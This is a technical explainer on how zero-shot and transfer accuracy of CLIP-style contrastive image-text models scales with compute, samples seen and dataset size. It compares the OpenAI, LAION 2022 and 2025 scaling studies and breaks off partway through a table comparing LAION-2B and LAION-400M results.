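# How predictably does the transfer accuracy of contrastive image-text models scale with samples seen and training data?

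## What is a contrastive image-text model, and what does "downstream transfer" measure?

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and its own caption receive similar vectors. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Training on the web pairs is called pre-training, and any task the trained model is then used for is a downstream task. Downstream transfer is how well the model does on such a task. For example, it might have to sort photographs into a thousand categories, even though its training objective contained no fixed list of categories.

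Larger models trained on more pairs generally transfer better. Whether the improvement is predictable matters in practice because the largest runs are expensive. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) spent about 230,000 GPU-hours on a single model. A curve that predicted its transfer accuracy from cheaper runs would have been useful.

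### How training works

The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer of the kind used for language models. A learned linear map takes the output of each encoder into a shared space, where the vectors are then rescaled to length one. The dot product of two vectors is therefore their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

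A training step starts with a batch of N image-caption pairs. The encoders turn them into N image vectors and N text vectors, and the code computes the similarity of every image with every caption, which gives an N by N table. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal and lower the rest. The quantity it minimises is the InfoNCE loss, applied in both directions:

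$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image i and caption j, and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. The first term is the loss for picking the right caption for an image, and the second is the loss for picking the right image for a caption. The name InfoNCE comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), where it is the cross-entropy of identifying one true match among N candidates. In the textbook version, as in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the wrong candidates are independent random draws. CLIP instead uses the other captions and images in the batch, so if two photographs of dogs land in the same batch, each one's caption counts as wrong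 for the other.

Three invented pairs show the arithmetic. Suppose the similarities are:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a birthday cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| bicycle photo | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| cake photo | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With τ = 0.1, the first row becomes 3, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0. The true caption gets 20.1/23.8, or 84% of the probability. The bicycle photo's caption gets only 57%, because the photo lies nearly as close to the dog caption, and the cake photo's caption gets 84%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.17, 0.55 and 0.17, with a mean of 0.30. Down the columns, the true images get 71%, 69% and 88%, and the mean negative logarithm is 0.28. The loss is the average of the two means, 0.29. Encoders that could not tell the pairs apart would score ln 3, or 1.10.

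OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step computed about 1.07 billion similarities, and a model that gave every candidate equal probability would have a loss of 10.4. The loss tends to rise with batch size because it is harder to pick the right match from more candidates, which makes losses hard to compare between projects that use different batch sizes. Accuracy seems to depend much less on batch size. Cherti and colleagues, who trained with batches of up to about 88,000 pairs, found differences of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points when they varied the size from 32,000 upwards.

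Radford and colleagues first trained a model to write captions, but found it more efficient to train one to match images with whole captions. A transformer that predicted captions word by word learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred. Replacing the simpler model's objective with the contrastive one improved efficiency by another factor of four.

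### Four ways to measure transfer

Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples. The experimenter puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the result through the text encoder, which produces one vector per class. The image encoder turns the test picture into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The class vectors are in effect the weights of a linear classifier.

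The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird, and the bare class name doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet from the template alone and another 3.5 from averaging the vectors of 80 templates. Across 36 datasets, the two changes together raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average, about as much as quadrupling the compute. A scaling curve is therefore reliable only if its prompts stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025), a denser follow-up to Cherti and colleagues, kept the same prompts, class names and evaluation code, which is a reason to trust comparisons between the two studies.

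The term "zero-shot" can also mislead. In older computer vision, it meant recognising categories absent from training. For CLIP, it means doing well on a dataset without using that dataset's training images, but web captions often mention common categories such as dogs and bicycles. On many benchmarks, the score therefore reflects how well the model recognises familiar categories in different kinds of pictures, more than its ability to perform new tasks.

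A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen image encoder's features for labelled images. Cherti and colleagues trained probes on 10 images per class, 25 images per class and the full training set. Because the zero-shot classifier is also linear, the accuracy of a probe trained with many labels is a rough upper bound on zero-shot accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below the probe's on most datasets.

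Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights on the labelled data. It usually gives the highest accuracy, but it can hide weaknesses left by pre-training by repairing them, so OpenAI's team preferred probes for comparing models. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned some models directly on ImageNet and others first on a related 12,000-class dataset, then on ImageNet. In a separate experiment, they tuned one encoder on eight tasks at once while keeping the text-derived classifiers fixed.

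In the last protocol, retrieval, the computer ranks all test images by their similarity to a given caption, or all captions by their similarity to a given image, without using classes. Recall@5 is the share of queries with a correct match among the top five results. If each caption has one correct image among 5,000, ranking the images at random would give an expected Recall@5 of 0.1%.

### The benchmarks

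Most of the evidence on scaling comes from a small group of test sets. The sizes below are from *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which describes the public dataset used to train many of the open models.

| Benchmark | Test images | Classes | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 1,000 | web photographs of objects and animals |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | a fresh sample, collected the same way |
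| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | artistic renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 113 | household objects at odd angles |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 100 | very small images |
| VTAB+ | 35 tasks | 2 to 1,000 | average over many kinds of task |
| MS-COCO | 5,000 | none | retrieval |
| Flickr30K | 1,000 | none | retrieval |

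The five shifted versions of ImageNet keep some or all of its categories but use different pictures. V2 changes the least. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a collection procedure that closely followed the original, and classifiers of the time ranked in almost exactly the same order on both datasets. For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). They took the pictures at home, so the images are unlikely to have been in any web crawl.

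ImageNet-A is unusual because it was built to be hard for one particular network. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the procedure, which was to download photographs and delete those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Schuhmann and colleagues doubt that gains on ImageNet-A carry over to anything else.

Raw scores on these sets are not directly comparable. Cherti and colleagues' largest-compute model scored 89.3% on ImageNet-R and 78.0% on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that it recognizes cartoons better than photographs, because ImageNet-R has only a fifth as many classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) explains that these classes were chosen partly so that annotators would not have to distinguish between categories as similar as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

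The shifted sets are useful because accuracy on them can change independently of accuracy on ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven shifted datasets fell slightly. Much of what the probe learned from the labels was therefore specific to ImageNet.

VTAB+ is an unweighted average over 35 classification tasks, which range from identifying flower species and traffic signs to counting objects in synthetic scenes. A 711-image test of estimating the distance to the nearest car therefore counts as much as ImageNet's 50,000-image test. The 35 tasks include ImageNet, five of its variants and CIFAR-100, so a smooth VTAB+ curve is only partly independent of the results on those datasets.

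Some test images might also have been in the training data. Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image-text pairs, and found near-duplicates of about 1% of ImageNet's test images and 5% of ImageNet-Sketch's. Removing the duplicates from the test sets changed their best model's score by 0.1 points on ImageNet-R and less on ImageNet-Sketch. Their image-matching tool was simple, but leakage on this scale does not seem to explain much of the scores.

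### What grows when a model "scales"

Several quantities tend to rise together, and a claim about scaling is hard to interpret until they are apart.

Model size can mean the number of parameters or the amount of calculation per image, and models with similar parameter counts can require different amounts of calculation. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 both have about 150 million parameters, including the text encoder. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224, B/32 processes 49 patches and B/16 processes 196. B/16 therefore needs 20.6 billion multiply-adds (GMAC) per image-text pair, compared with 7.4 billion for B/32.

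Samples seen is the number of image-text pairs processed during training, counting repeats. Unique samples is the number of different pairs in the dataset, and the repetition factor is samples seen divided by unique samples. OpenAI went through its private WIT-400M set 32 times, which makes 12.8 billion samples seen from 400 million unique ones. Training compute is the compute used per sample times the samples seen.

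| Run | GMAC per sample | Samples seen | Unique samples | Repetition | Compute (GMAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 on WIT-400M | 87.7 | 12.8 billion | 400 million | 32 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| ViT-L/14 on LAION-80M | 87.7 | 34 billion | 80 million | 425 | 3.0 × 10¹² |
| ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B | 87.7 | 34 billion | 2.3 billion | 15 | 3.0 × 10¹² |
| ViT-B/32 on LAION-2B | 7.4 | 34 billion | 2.3 billion | 15 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |

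The two middle runs used the same amount of compute and would sit at the same point on a compute axis, even though one trained on 29 times as many different images. Nezhurina and colleagues count floating-point operations, while the 2022 study counts multiply-adds, so their figure for the same training run is almost twice as large. A constant factor like this shifts a curve sideways without changing its slope.

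Two training sets of equal size can hold quite different pictures, depending on how they were collected. OpenAI built WIT-400M by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The LAION sets come from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Schuhmann and colleagues used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard English pairs with an image-text similarity below 0.28.

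### Power laws and floors

Scaling studies usually describe error, meaning 100% minus accuracy or minus recall. A power law has the form

$$E = b\,C^{-a}$$

where E is the error, C the compute, and a and b are positive constants estimated from the data. The scaling exponent a sets the rate of improvement. Taking logarithms gives log E = log b − a log C, so on a plot where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, the law is a straight line falling with slope a.

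Cherti and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of about 0.11 for zero-shot ImageNet error with open data. With an exponent of 0.11, doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^(−0.11), or 0.927, which cuts it by about 7%. That lowers a 30% error rate by 2.2 percentage points and a 20% error rate by 1.5. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.11), or about 545, times the compute.

Error cannot fall to zero on most benchmarks, since some labels are wrong and some pictures ambiguous. A second form therefore adds an irreducible error, $E_\infty$:

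$$E = b\,C^{-a} + E_\infty$$

On the log-log plot this looks like a line at first, then bends and levels off at $E_\infty$. The bend can be hard to see. The next table compares a plain power law with one that has a 10% floor. Both have exponent 0.11 and start from 40% error.

| Compute | Error, no floor | Error, 10% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 24.1% | 28.1% |
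| 1,000 | 18.7% | 24.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8% | 16.6% |

Over the first thousandfold increase, successive tenfold steps cut the error in the last column by 17%, 16% and 14%. With only a few noisy measurements, that would look like a straight line. But with the floor, going from 30% error to 15% takes about 300,000 times the compute, compared with 545 times without it, and going below 10% is impossible.

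Nezhurina and colleagues use a version with one more constant, which they add to the compute before raising it to a power, because very small models perform near chance and barely improve at first. Their curve is flat on the left, falls in the middle and flattens again on the right.

In the older study, Cherti and colleagues divided the compute axis into bins and fitted the line only to the best model in each, so the line describes well-chosen combinations of model and data. A badly matched combination can lie far above it.

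### Two meanings of "predictable"

Radford and colleagues wrote that transfer performance is "a smoothly predictable function of compute". They had fitted a straight log-log line to the average error of five ResNet models spanning a 44-fold range of compute, and the line passed close to all five points. This is predictability in the weak sense that a simple curve summarises measurements already made.

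The stronger sense is that the curve correctly predicts the result for a larger model that nobody has trained yet. A good fit does not guarantee this, as Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They pre-trained an ordinary image classifier on a private Google dataset and fitted a power law with a floor to its ImageNet error at up to 500 million training examples. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the points almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 best predicted the error between one and two billion examples. Halving the reducible part of the error takes about 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24, but less than 6 times as much with 0.40.

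Their remedy was to judge a curve by its errors on points left out of the fit. Nezhurina and colleagues did this for CLIP, fitting only runs below a compute threshold and checking the curve against runs above it. This is a fairer test than closeness of fit, though the researchers already have the results of the held-out runs. Cherti and colleagues went further and published predictions for combinations of model and samples seen that they had not trained, including 79.1% on ImageNet for a ViT-g/14 model with 34 billion samples seen.

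Two identical training runs in the same study scored 63.3% and 63.7%, so an error of a few tenths of a point in such a forecast means little. An accurate forecast can also mean little. The best model already trained in the study scored 78.0%, and someone who knew nothing about scaling laws could have guessed an improvement of about a point.

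## How has scaling been measured, from OpenAI's CLIP to the open reproductions?

Most of the evidence on how CLIP's accuracy scales comes from three sets of training runs. OpenAI varied only model size. The two open studies also varied the number of samples seen, one with a few very large runs and the other with many smaller ones.

| | Radford and colleagues (2021) | Cherti and colleagues (2022) | Nezhurina and colleagues (2025) |
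|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoders | 5 ResNets | 5 ViTs | 15 ViTs |
| Samples seen | 12.8 billion | 3, 13 and 34 billion | 11 values, 1.28 million to 3.07 billion |
| Training pairs | 400 million, private | 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion, public | 1.4 billion, public |
| Highest repetition factor | 32 | 425 | 2.2 |
| Range of compute | 44-fold | about 300-fold | about 160,000-fold |

### OpenAI's five ResNets

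Radford and colleagues trained all five ResNets on the same number of samples, so compute per image could stand in for training compute. Compute per image ranged from about 6 billion operations for the smallest network to 266 billion for the largest. The increase came partly from making the networks deeper and wider, and partly from giving the largest one images 448 pixels across instead of 224.

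Radford and colleagues' straight log-log line plots error averaged over 39 zero-shot evaluations on 36 datasets. The curves for single evaluations were much less smooth. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether this came from chance differences between training runs or whether accuracy on some tasks actually falls at certain model sizes. The plot shows only one run of each model, and they would have needed several to distinguish the two explanations.

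Averaging hides this kind of noise. If the random errors on the 39 evaluations were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √39, or about 6. Random swings of 3 points on each task would then move the average by only about half a point. So the smooth mean is good evidence about the average over these tasks, but rather weak evidence about any one of them.

OpenAI's team estimated from the trend that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more compute to reach the overall state of the art, which they called infeasible on the hardware of the time. This estimate extends a trend measured over 1.6 orders of magnitude of compute by another three. An irreducible error would raise the estimate, perhaps by a lot. The later open studies can't settle whether the estimate is right, because their largest run used only about six times the compute of OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

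The design also could not show how accuracy changes with more samples or more data, because both were held fixed. OpenAI tuned the training settings on the smallest ResNet, for a single pass over the data, and then adjusted them by rule of thumb for the larger models, so some of those may have performed below their best. Nobody outside OpenAI could add a point to the curve, because they did not have WIT-400M.

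### Rebuilding CLIP on public data

LAION-400M made it possible to reproduce CLIP. Schuhmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14 models on it with the OpenCLIP code, copying OpenAI's hyperparameters and using 128 to 400 A100 GPUs. The B/32 model saw 13 billion samples and reached 62.9% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. OpenAI had reported 63.2% for its B/32, and Cherti and colleagues measured 63.35% when they evaluated OpenAI's model. The difference between the LAION and OpenAI models is about what one would expect between two identical runs.

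The larger models matched OpenAI's less closely. B/16 was 1.3 points behind OpenAI's version and L/14 was 2.8 points behind. The gap widened with model size, so a reproduction that stopped at B/32 would have missed it. The two B/32 models had similar ImageNet scores but differed considerably on some other tasks. The LAION model scored 79.2% at telling apart 196 types of car, compared with 59.7% for OpenAI's, but only 37.4% on handwritten digits, compared with 48.3%.

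The reproduction was also not fully independent of OpenAI, because the English pairs in its LAION training sets had been filtered with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. OpenAI had not yet released its larger models when the work began. When Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B, the larger collection that contains LAION-2B, filtering by similarity removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate images.

### The 29-run grid

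A public dataset let researchers vary the amount of data as well as the model. Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14 on LAION-80M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B, with 3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen, for 27 runs in all. They added two larger models trained on LAION-2B, an H/14 with 34 billion samples seen and a g/14 with 13 billion.

The 29 runs took about 1.06 million GPU-hours, and the last two used a third of that. Because of this, the grid has the fewest runs at the largest scales, where a forecaster would most like to have measurements. The g/14 model scored 76.7% on ImageNet and the smaller H/14 scored 78.0%, but g/14 had seen fewer than half as many samples. Neither size has another run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of samples seen.

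Each number of samples had its own training run with its own cosine schedule. Under such a schedule, the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve to its minimum at the planned end of training. If a 34-billion-sample run had been stopped after 13 billion samples, its learning rate would still have been high, and the model would have looked worse than one whose schedule ended there. Separate runs are fairer but take more compute, since for a given model and dataset the three runs process 50 billion samples in total, compared with 34 billion for a single long run.

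Training became unstable for L/14 and the larger models, with sudden spikes in the loss. Reducing the learning rate and clipping the gradients did not help. The team fixed the problem by switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wider range of magnitudes than their previous format. Without this fix, the largest models might have fallen below the trend for reasons unrelated to scale.

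### From runs to a line

Cherti and colleagues derived a scaling law from these runs by fitting a straight line on log-log axes to the best run in each compute bin.

Near 2.5 × 10¹¹ GMAC there are nine runs: B/32 with 34 billion samples seen, B/16 with 13 billion and L/14 with 3 billion, each on three datasets. Their ImageNet accuracy ranges from 56.4% (B/32 on LAION-80M) to 69.3% (L/14 on LAION-400M). If one bin covers all nine, only the 69.3% run affects the line, and the other eight are discarded.

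For zero-shot error on ImageNet, the line for LAION models is

$$E = 5.86\,C^{-0.11}$$

where E is a fraction and C is in GMAC. The H/14 run used 191 × 34 billion, or 6.5 × 10¹², GMAC. The curve gives an accuracy of 78.1% there, and the model scored 78.0%. For B/32 with 34 billion samples of LAION-2B the curve gives 68.5% and the model scored 66.5%. This is not exactly a failed prediction, since training such a small model for so long isn't the best use of that compute.

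These calculations need a more precise exponent than the formula shows. An exponent of about 0.1114 reproduces the published predictions, including 79.1% for ViT-g/14, while 0.11 gives 78.2% for that model. Rounding alone causes this difference because the exponent is applied to a number of around ten trillion.

The line is fitted to at most about nine points, because the 29 runs lie at only about nine distinct levels of compute. None of the nine runs on LAION-80M can be among those points, since a run with the same model and samples seen on more data always did better. Using only the best run at each level also introduces a bias. The best of nine runs is more likely to be close to the best achievable result than a lone run is, and at the top of the range every candidate was a lone run or one of three. If H/14 and g/14 could have done better with other settings or more samples, the true curve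 is steeper than the fitted one. But the formula has no term for irreducible error, which makes long extrapolations from it too optimistic. I don't see how to tell from these runs which of the two errors is larger.

### The control runs

Several smaller experiments tested whether something other than scale affected the scores. In each, the models saw 13 billion samples drawn from about 400 million unique image-text pairs.

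| What differed | Model | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of about 32,000, then about 86,000 | B/32 | 62.9%, 63.37% |
| Batch of about 32,000, then about 64,000 | B/16 | 67.34%, 67.86% |
| Batch of about 38,000, then about 86,000 | L/14 | 72.8%, 72.98% |
| Nothing (two identical runs) | B/32 | 63.28%, 63.67% |
| LAION-400M, then a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B | B/32 | 63.37%, 63.56% |

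The identical runs differ by 0.39 points, which is as large as the differences in most of the other comparisons. Cherti and colleagues give the run-to-run variance as about 0.1%, but the two scores imply a standard deviation closer to 0.3 points. Two runs of the smallest model are too few to estimate either number reliably. They also report two scores for B/32 with 34 billion samples of LAION-2B, 66.5% and 65.6%, a larger gap than any in the table.

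The differences between batch sizes are small, but all three comparisons favour the larger batch, so they could bias results in the main grid, which mixes batch sizes. With 13 billion samples, B/32 scored 63.2% on LAION-400M with batches of 86,016 and 62.5% on LAION-2B with batches of 32,768. Judging by the control experiment, batch size and the accompanying change in learning rate could explain about two thirds of the larger dataset's apparent disadvantage. Effects of several points, such as those between model sizes, are too large for batch size to explain.

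LAION-400M is not part of LAION-2B. The LAION team collected the two separately, though with the same procedure, so switching from one to the other could change the kind of data as well as the amount. The comparison with a random subset is a check for this. The 0.19-point difference gives no sign of a change in the kind of data, at least for B/32 on ImageNet.

The team also tested whether the order of the data affected accuracy. For some large runs, they had drawn samples at random instead of going through the whole dataset before repeating any, which made runs easier to save and restart. Accuracy differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points between the two methods. However, the test drew 32 times as many samples as the dataset contains, so almost every pair would have appeared. A run with 3 billion samples of LAION-2B makes little more than one pass. If the draws are independent, one pass's worth misses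 about 37% of the pairs, so the number of unique samples in such a run could be well below the size of the dataset.

The search for test images in the training data used perceptual hashing, which reduces each picture to a short fingerprint that changes little when the picture is cropped, blurred or rescaled. Besides the overlaps with ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, it flagged 3.8% of ImageNet-R, about 1% of each retrieval set and 0.02% of CIFAR-100. Some of these matches were false, especially for sketches on plain backgrounds. A more serious limitation is that the team searched LAION-400M, but the H/14 model they re-tested without the duplicates was trained on LAION-2B. That dataset is more than five times larger and could contain more of the test images.

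### A denser grid with little repetition

Nezhurina and colleagues, including several people from the 2022 study, later criticised that study for using only three values of samples seen and for repeating data. By their count, the two larger values required about 6 and 17 passes through even LAION-2B. Models learn less from repeated pairs than from new ones. If the runs with the most compute also repeat data the most, their accuracy will be lower than it would be with fresh data, and the fitted line will be too shallow.

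Their own grid combined five image encoder sizes, from S to H, with three patch sizes, and ran from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples seen. They trained mainly on DataComp-1.4B, with further runs on Re-LAION-1.4B and DFN-1.4B. All three are public sets of about 1.4 billion pairs, so even the longest runs went through the data only 2.2 times. Throughout, they trained both standard CLIP and MaMMUT, which adds a captioning loss to the contrastive loss.

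They also searched over batch size, learning rate and warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) for each training run. This tuning matters most for the smallest runs. With OpenAI's batch size of 32,768, a run of 1.28 million samples would update the weights only 39 times. The best small runs used batches of 512, which allow 2,500 updates. Without the tuning, small runs would perform worse than they could, and the curve would appear to fall faster than it does.

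The resulting curve is much better supported, with 25 CLIP runs on DataComp-1.4B lying on the frontier of lowest error for their compute. But the team achieved this density by leaving out the largest scales. Their largest CLIP run, an H/14 with 3.07 billion samples, used about 1.1 × 10¹² GFLOPs, while the H/14 run of 2022 used eleven times as much. Much of the 160,000-fold range also covers models that are barely better than chance, which help to fit the low-compute end of the curve but contribute little to a forecast at the high-compute end.

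The fitted curve for zero-shot ImageNet error is

$$E = 57.9\,(C + 9.7\times 10^{7})^{-0.227} + 0.111$$

with C in GFLOPs. (The paper prints the offset as 18.391, which has to be a natural logarithm, since otherwise the smallest runs would have an error above 100%.) The exponent looks twice as large as the 0.11 of the LAION line, but the two numbers measure different things. Here the exponent applies only to the part of the error above the 11.1% floor. The slope of the total error on a log-log plot is about 0.17 at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs and 0.11 at 10¹². In the range where both studies have large models, then, the curves fall at similar rates, despite the differences in data and design. Someone who compared only the exponents would conclude the opposite.

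The floor itself is uncertain. Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the analysis with a constant learning rate, which takes less compute because one run gives usable measurements at many values of samples seen. CLIP's floor rose only from 11.1% to 12.1%, though its exponent fell from 0.227 to 0.168. MaMMUT's floor rose from 7.6% to 19.8%. A constant learning rate may well limit the accuracy a model can reach, but the change for MaMMUT is large enough to suggest treating the floor as a term that lets the curve bend rather than as a measurement of the best possible accuracy.

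To choose between formulas, the team compared their errors on the held-out runs above a compute threshold. With the lower of two thresholds, the typical error for CLIP was 1.3 points for the formula with a floor and 1.6 points for the one without. With the higher threshold, the errors were 0.6 and 1.7 points. This is decent evidence that the curve bends, but it rests on three held-out CLIP runs for the lower threshold and two for the higher, and the largest run used less than five times the compute of the lower threshold.

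The same test shows why the confidence intervals should be treated with caution, because the team calculated them from the uncertainty in the fitted constants, assuming that the formula is correct. Without a floor, and with the lower threshold, the formula gave an interval of 80.2% to 81.1% for the H/14 model, which scored 78.4%. The interval was narrow because the data constrained the constants tightly, even though the formula itself was wrong.

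The study took 2.27 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as its predecessor. But apart from the search over settings, the team ran each combination of model and number of samples only once with the cosine schedule, so they have no new estimate of the noise between identical runs. The measurements on DFN-1.4B stop at about 300 million samples. The team did not systematically vary the text encoder or the image resolution. Nearly all the tests are zero-shot, with fine-tuning only for segmentation (labelling every pixel in an image).

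Dead links also limit the use of public data. LAION distributes links and captions, not images, and about 30% of the links in Re-LAION's English set were dead by the time Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded it. They lost a similar share of DFN. Repeating the 2022 runs on exactly the same images now requires an old copy of them. The losses also restrict how far a curve for fresh data can extend. To keep repetition below three passes, as this study did, a run with 12.8 billion samples would need at least 4.3 billion different pairs, three times as many as the study's largest dataset contains.

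## How does accuracy change with samples seen, and when does repeating data stop helping?

A long training run needs either a very large dataset or many passes over a smaller one. In the 2022 grid, Cherti and colleagues separated these two effects by training three models for three lengths of time on each of three datasets. The table gives their zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Model | Samples seen | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
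|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 3 billion | 51.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| B/32 | 13 billion | 56.5 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| B/32 | 34 billion | 56.4 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| B/16 | 3 billion | 57.6 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| B/16 | 13 billion | 60.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| B/16 | 34 billion | 61.3 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| L/14 | 3 billion | 61.1 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| L/14 | 13 billion | 64.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| L/14 | 34 billion | 64.8 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

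Training on 3 billion samples takes about 38 passes through LAION-80M, 7 through LAION-400M and just over one through LAION-2B. Training on 13 billion takes about 160, 32 and 6 passes, and training on 34 billion takes 425, 84 and 15.

Trained on LAION-80M, B/32 gains 4.5 points of accuracy between 3 and 13 billion samples seen, but nothing more by 34 billion. Trained on LAION-2B, it gains 5.2 points over the first interval and another 3.9 over the second. B/16's gains also shrink on LAION-80M, from 2.7 points to 1.0.

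As samples seen increase from 3 billion to 13 billion and then 34 billion, L/14 trained on LAION-80M improves from 61.1% to 64.0% and then 64.8%. The last increase took 21 billion more samples, or about 1.8 × 10¹² GMAC, which is more compute than OpenAI used for its whole L/14 run. When trained on LAION-2B, the same model improves from 68.9% to 73.1% and then 75.2%. L/14 gained more from five times as much data than from eleven times as much training. It reached 69.3% with 3 billion samples from LAION-400M, but 64.8% with 34 billion from LAION-80M.

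Training on the small dataset can also cancel the advantage of a larger model. With 34 billion samples each, B/32 on LAION-2B scored 66.5% and L/14 on LAION-80M scored 64.8%, although B/32 used a twelfth of the compute. B/32 is still ahead if we use the lower of its two published scores, 65.6%. It also did better on the VTAB+ average (50.7% against 45.7%) and on finding MS-COCO images from captions (65.1% against 59.8%). But L/14 did better on the average of the five shifted versions of ImageNet (54.2% against 52.5%), so some of the benefit of size remained even with a heavily repeated dataset.

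The number of passes after which repeating data stops helping also depends on the benchmark. For L/14 on LAION-80M, the VTAB+ average peaked at 46.4% with 13 billion samples seen and fell to 45.7% at 34 billion. Over the same range, accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets rose by 2.0 points, more than twice the gain on ImageNet itself.

### The exponent along the samples axis

The scaling exponent of 0.11 for the LAION models comes from the best runs at each level of compute, so it mixes the effects of larger models and longer training. The exponent for longer training alone follows from two runs of one model:

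$$a = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_2)}{\ln(n_2/n_1)}$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors after $n_1$ and $n_2$ samples. L/14 on LAION-2B had 31.07% error after 3 billion samples and 24.80% after 34 billion. The logarithm of the ratio of errors is 0.225 and that of the ratio of samples is 2.43, which gives an exponent of 0.093. The same calculation for the other datasets, and for each half of the range, gives the following.

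| L/14 trained on | 3 to 13 billion | 13 to 34 billion | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-80M | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| LAION-400M | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| LAION-2B | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.093 |

Doubling the samples seen cuts the error by about 6% when the exponent is 0.093, but by less than 3% when it is 0.041. LAION-400M behaves almost like LAION-2B up to 13 billion samples seen and much more like LAION-80M after that.

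If L/14 runs vary as much as the two identical B/32 runs did, each exponent in the middle column is uncertain by about 0.01 to 0.02. The drop from 0.098 to 0.085 on LAION-2B could easily be noise, but the drop from 0.089 to 0.035 on LAION-400M probably isn't. Retrieval results support this. Between 13 and 34 billion samples, L/14's Recall@5 on MS-COCO images rose by 0.2 points with LAION-400M and by 1.9 with LAION-2B.

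### Can more data make a model worse?

In one row of the grid, where B/32 is trained on 13 billion samples, accuracy falls from 63.2% to 62.5% when the training set is LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M. Cherti and colleagues describe cases like this as "no change or deterioration" and attribute them to a bottleneck in which a model trained on too few samples cannot benefit from a larger dataset.

But the smaller batches of the LAION-2B run could explain about two thirds of this drop, and the rest is smaller than the gap between two identical runs of the model. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) also reports this kind of noise. It trained two small CLIP configurations with three random seeds each, and their average zero-shot scores had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.40 points. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two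 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.4. So there is no good evidence that the larger dataset reduced accuracy here.

The results are easier to interpret when all nine comparisons are sorted by batch size. The table shows how many points a model gained from training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, and an asterisk marks comparisons where the two runs had very different batch sizes.

| Model | 3 billion seen | 13 billion seen | 34 billion seen |
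|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | +0.2 | −0.7* | +2.4* |
| B/16 | −0.9 | +1.1* | +1.2 |
| L/14 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +1.3 |

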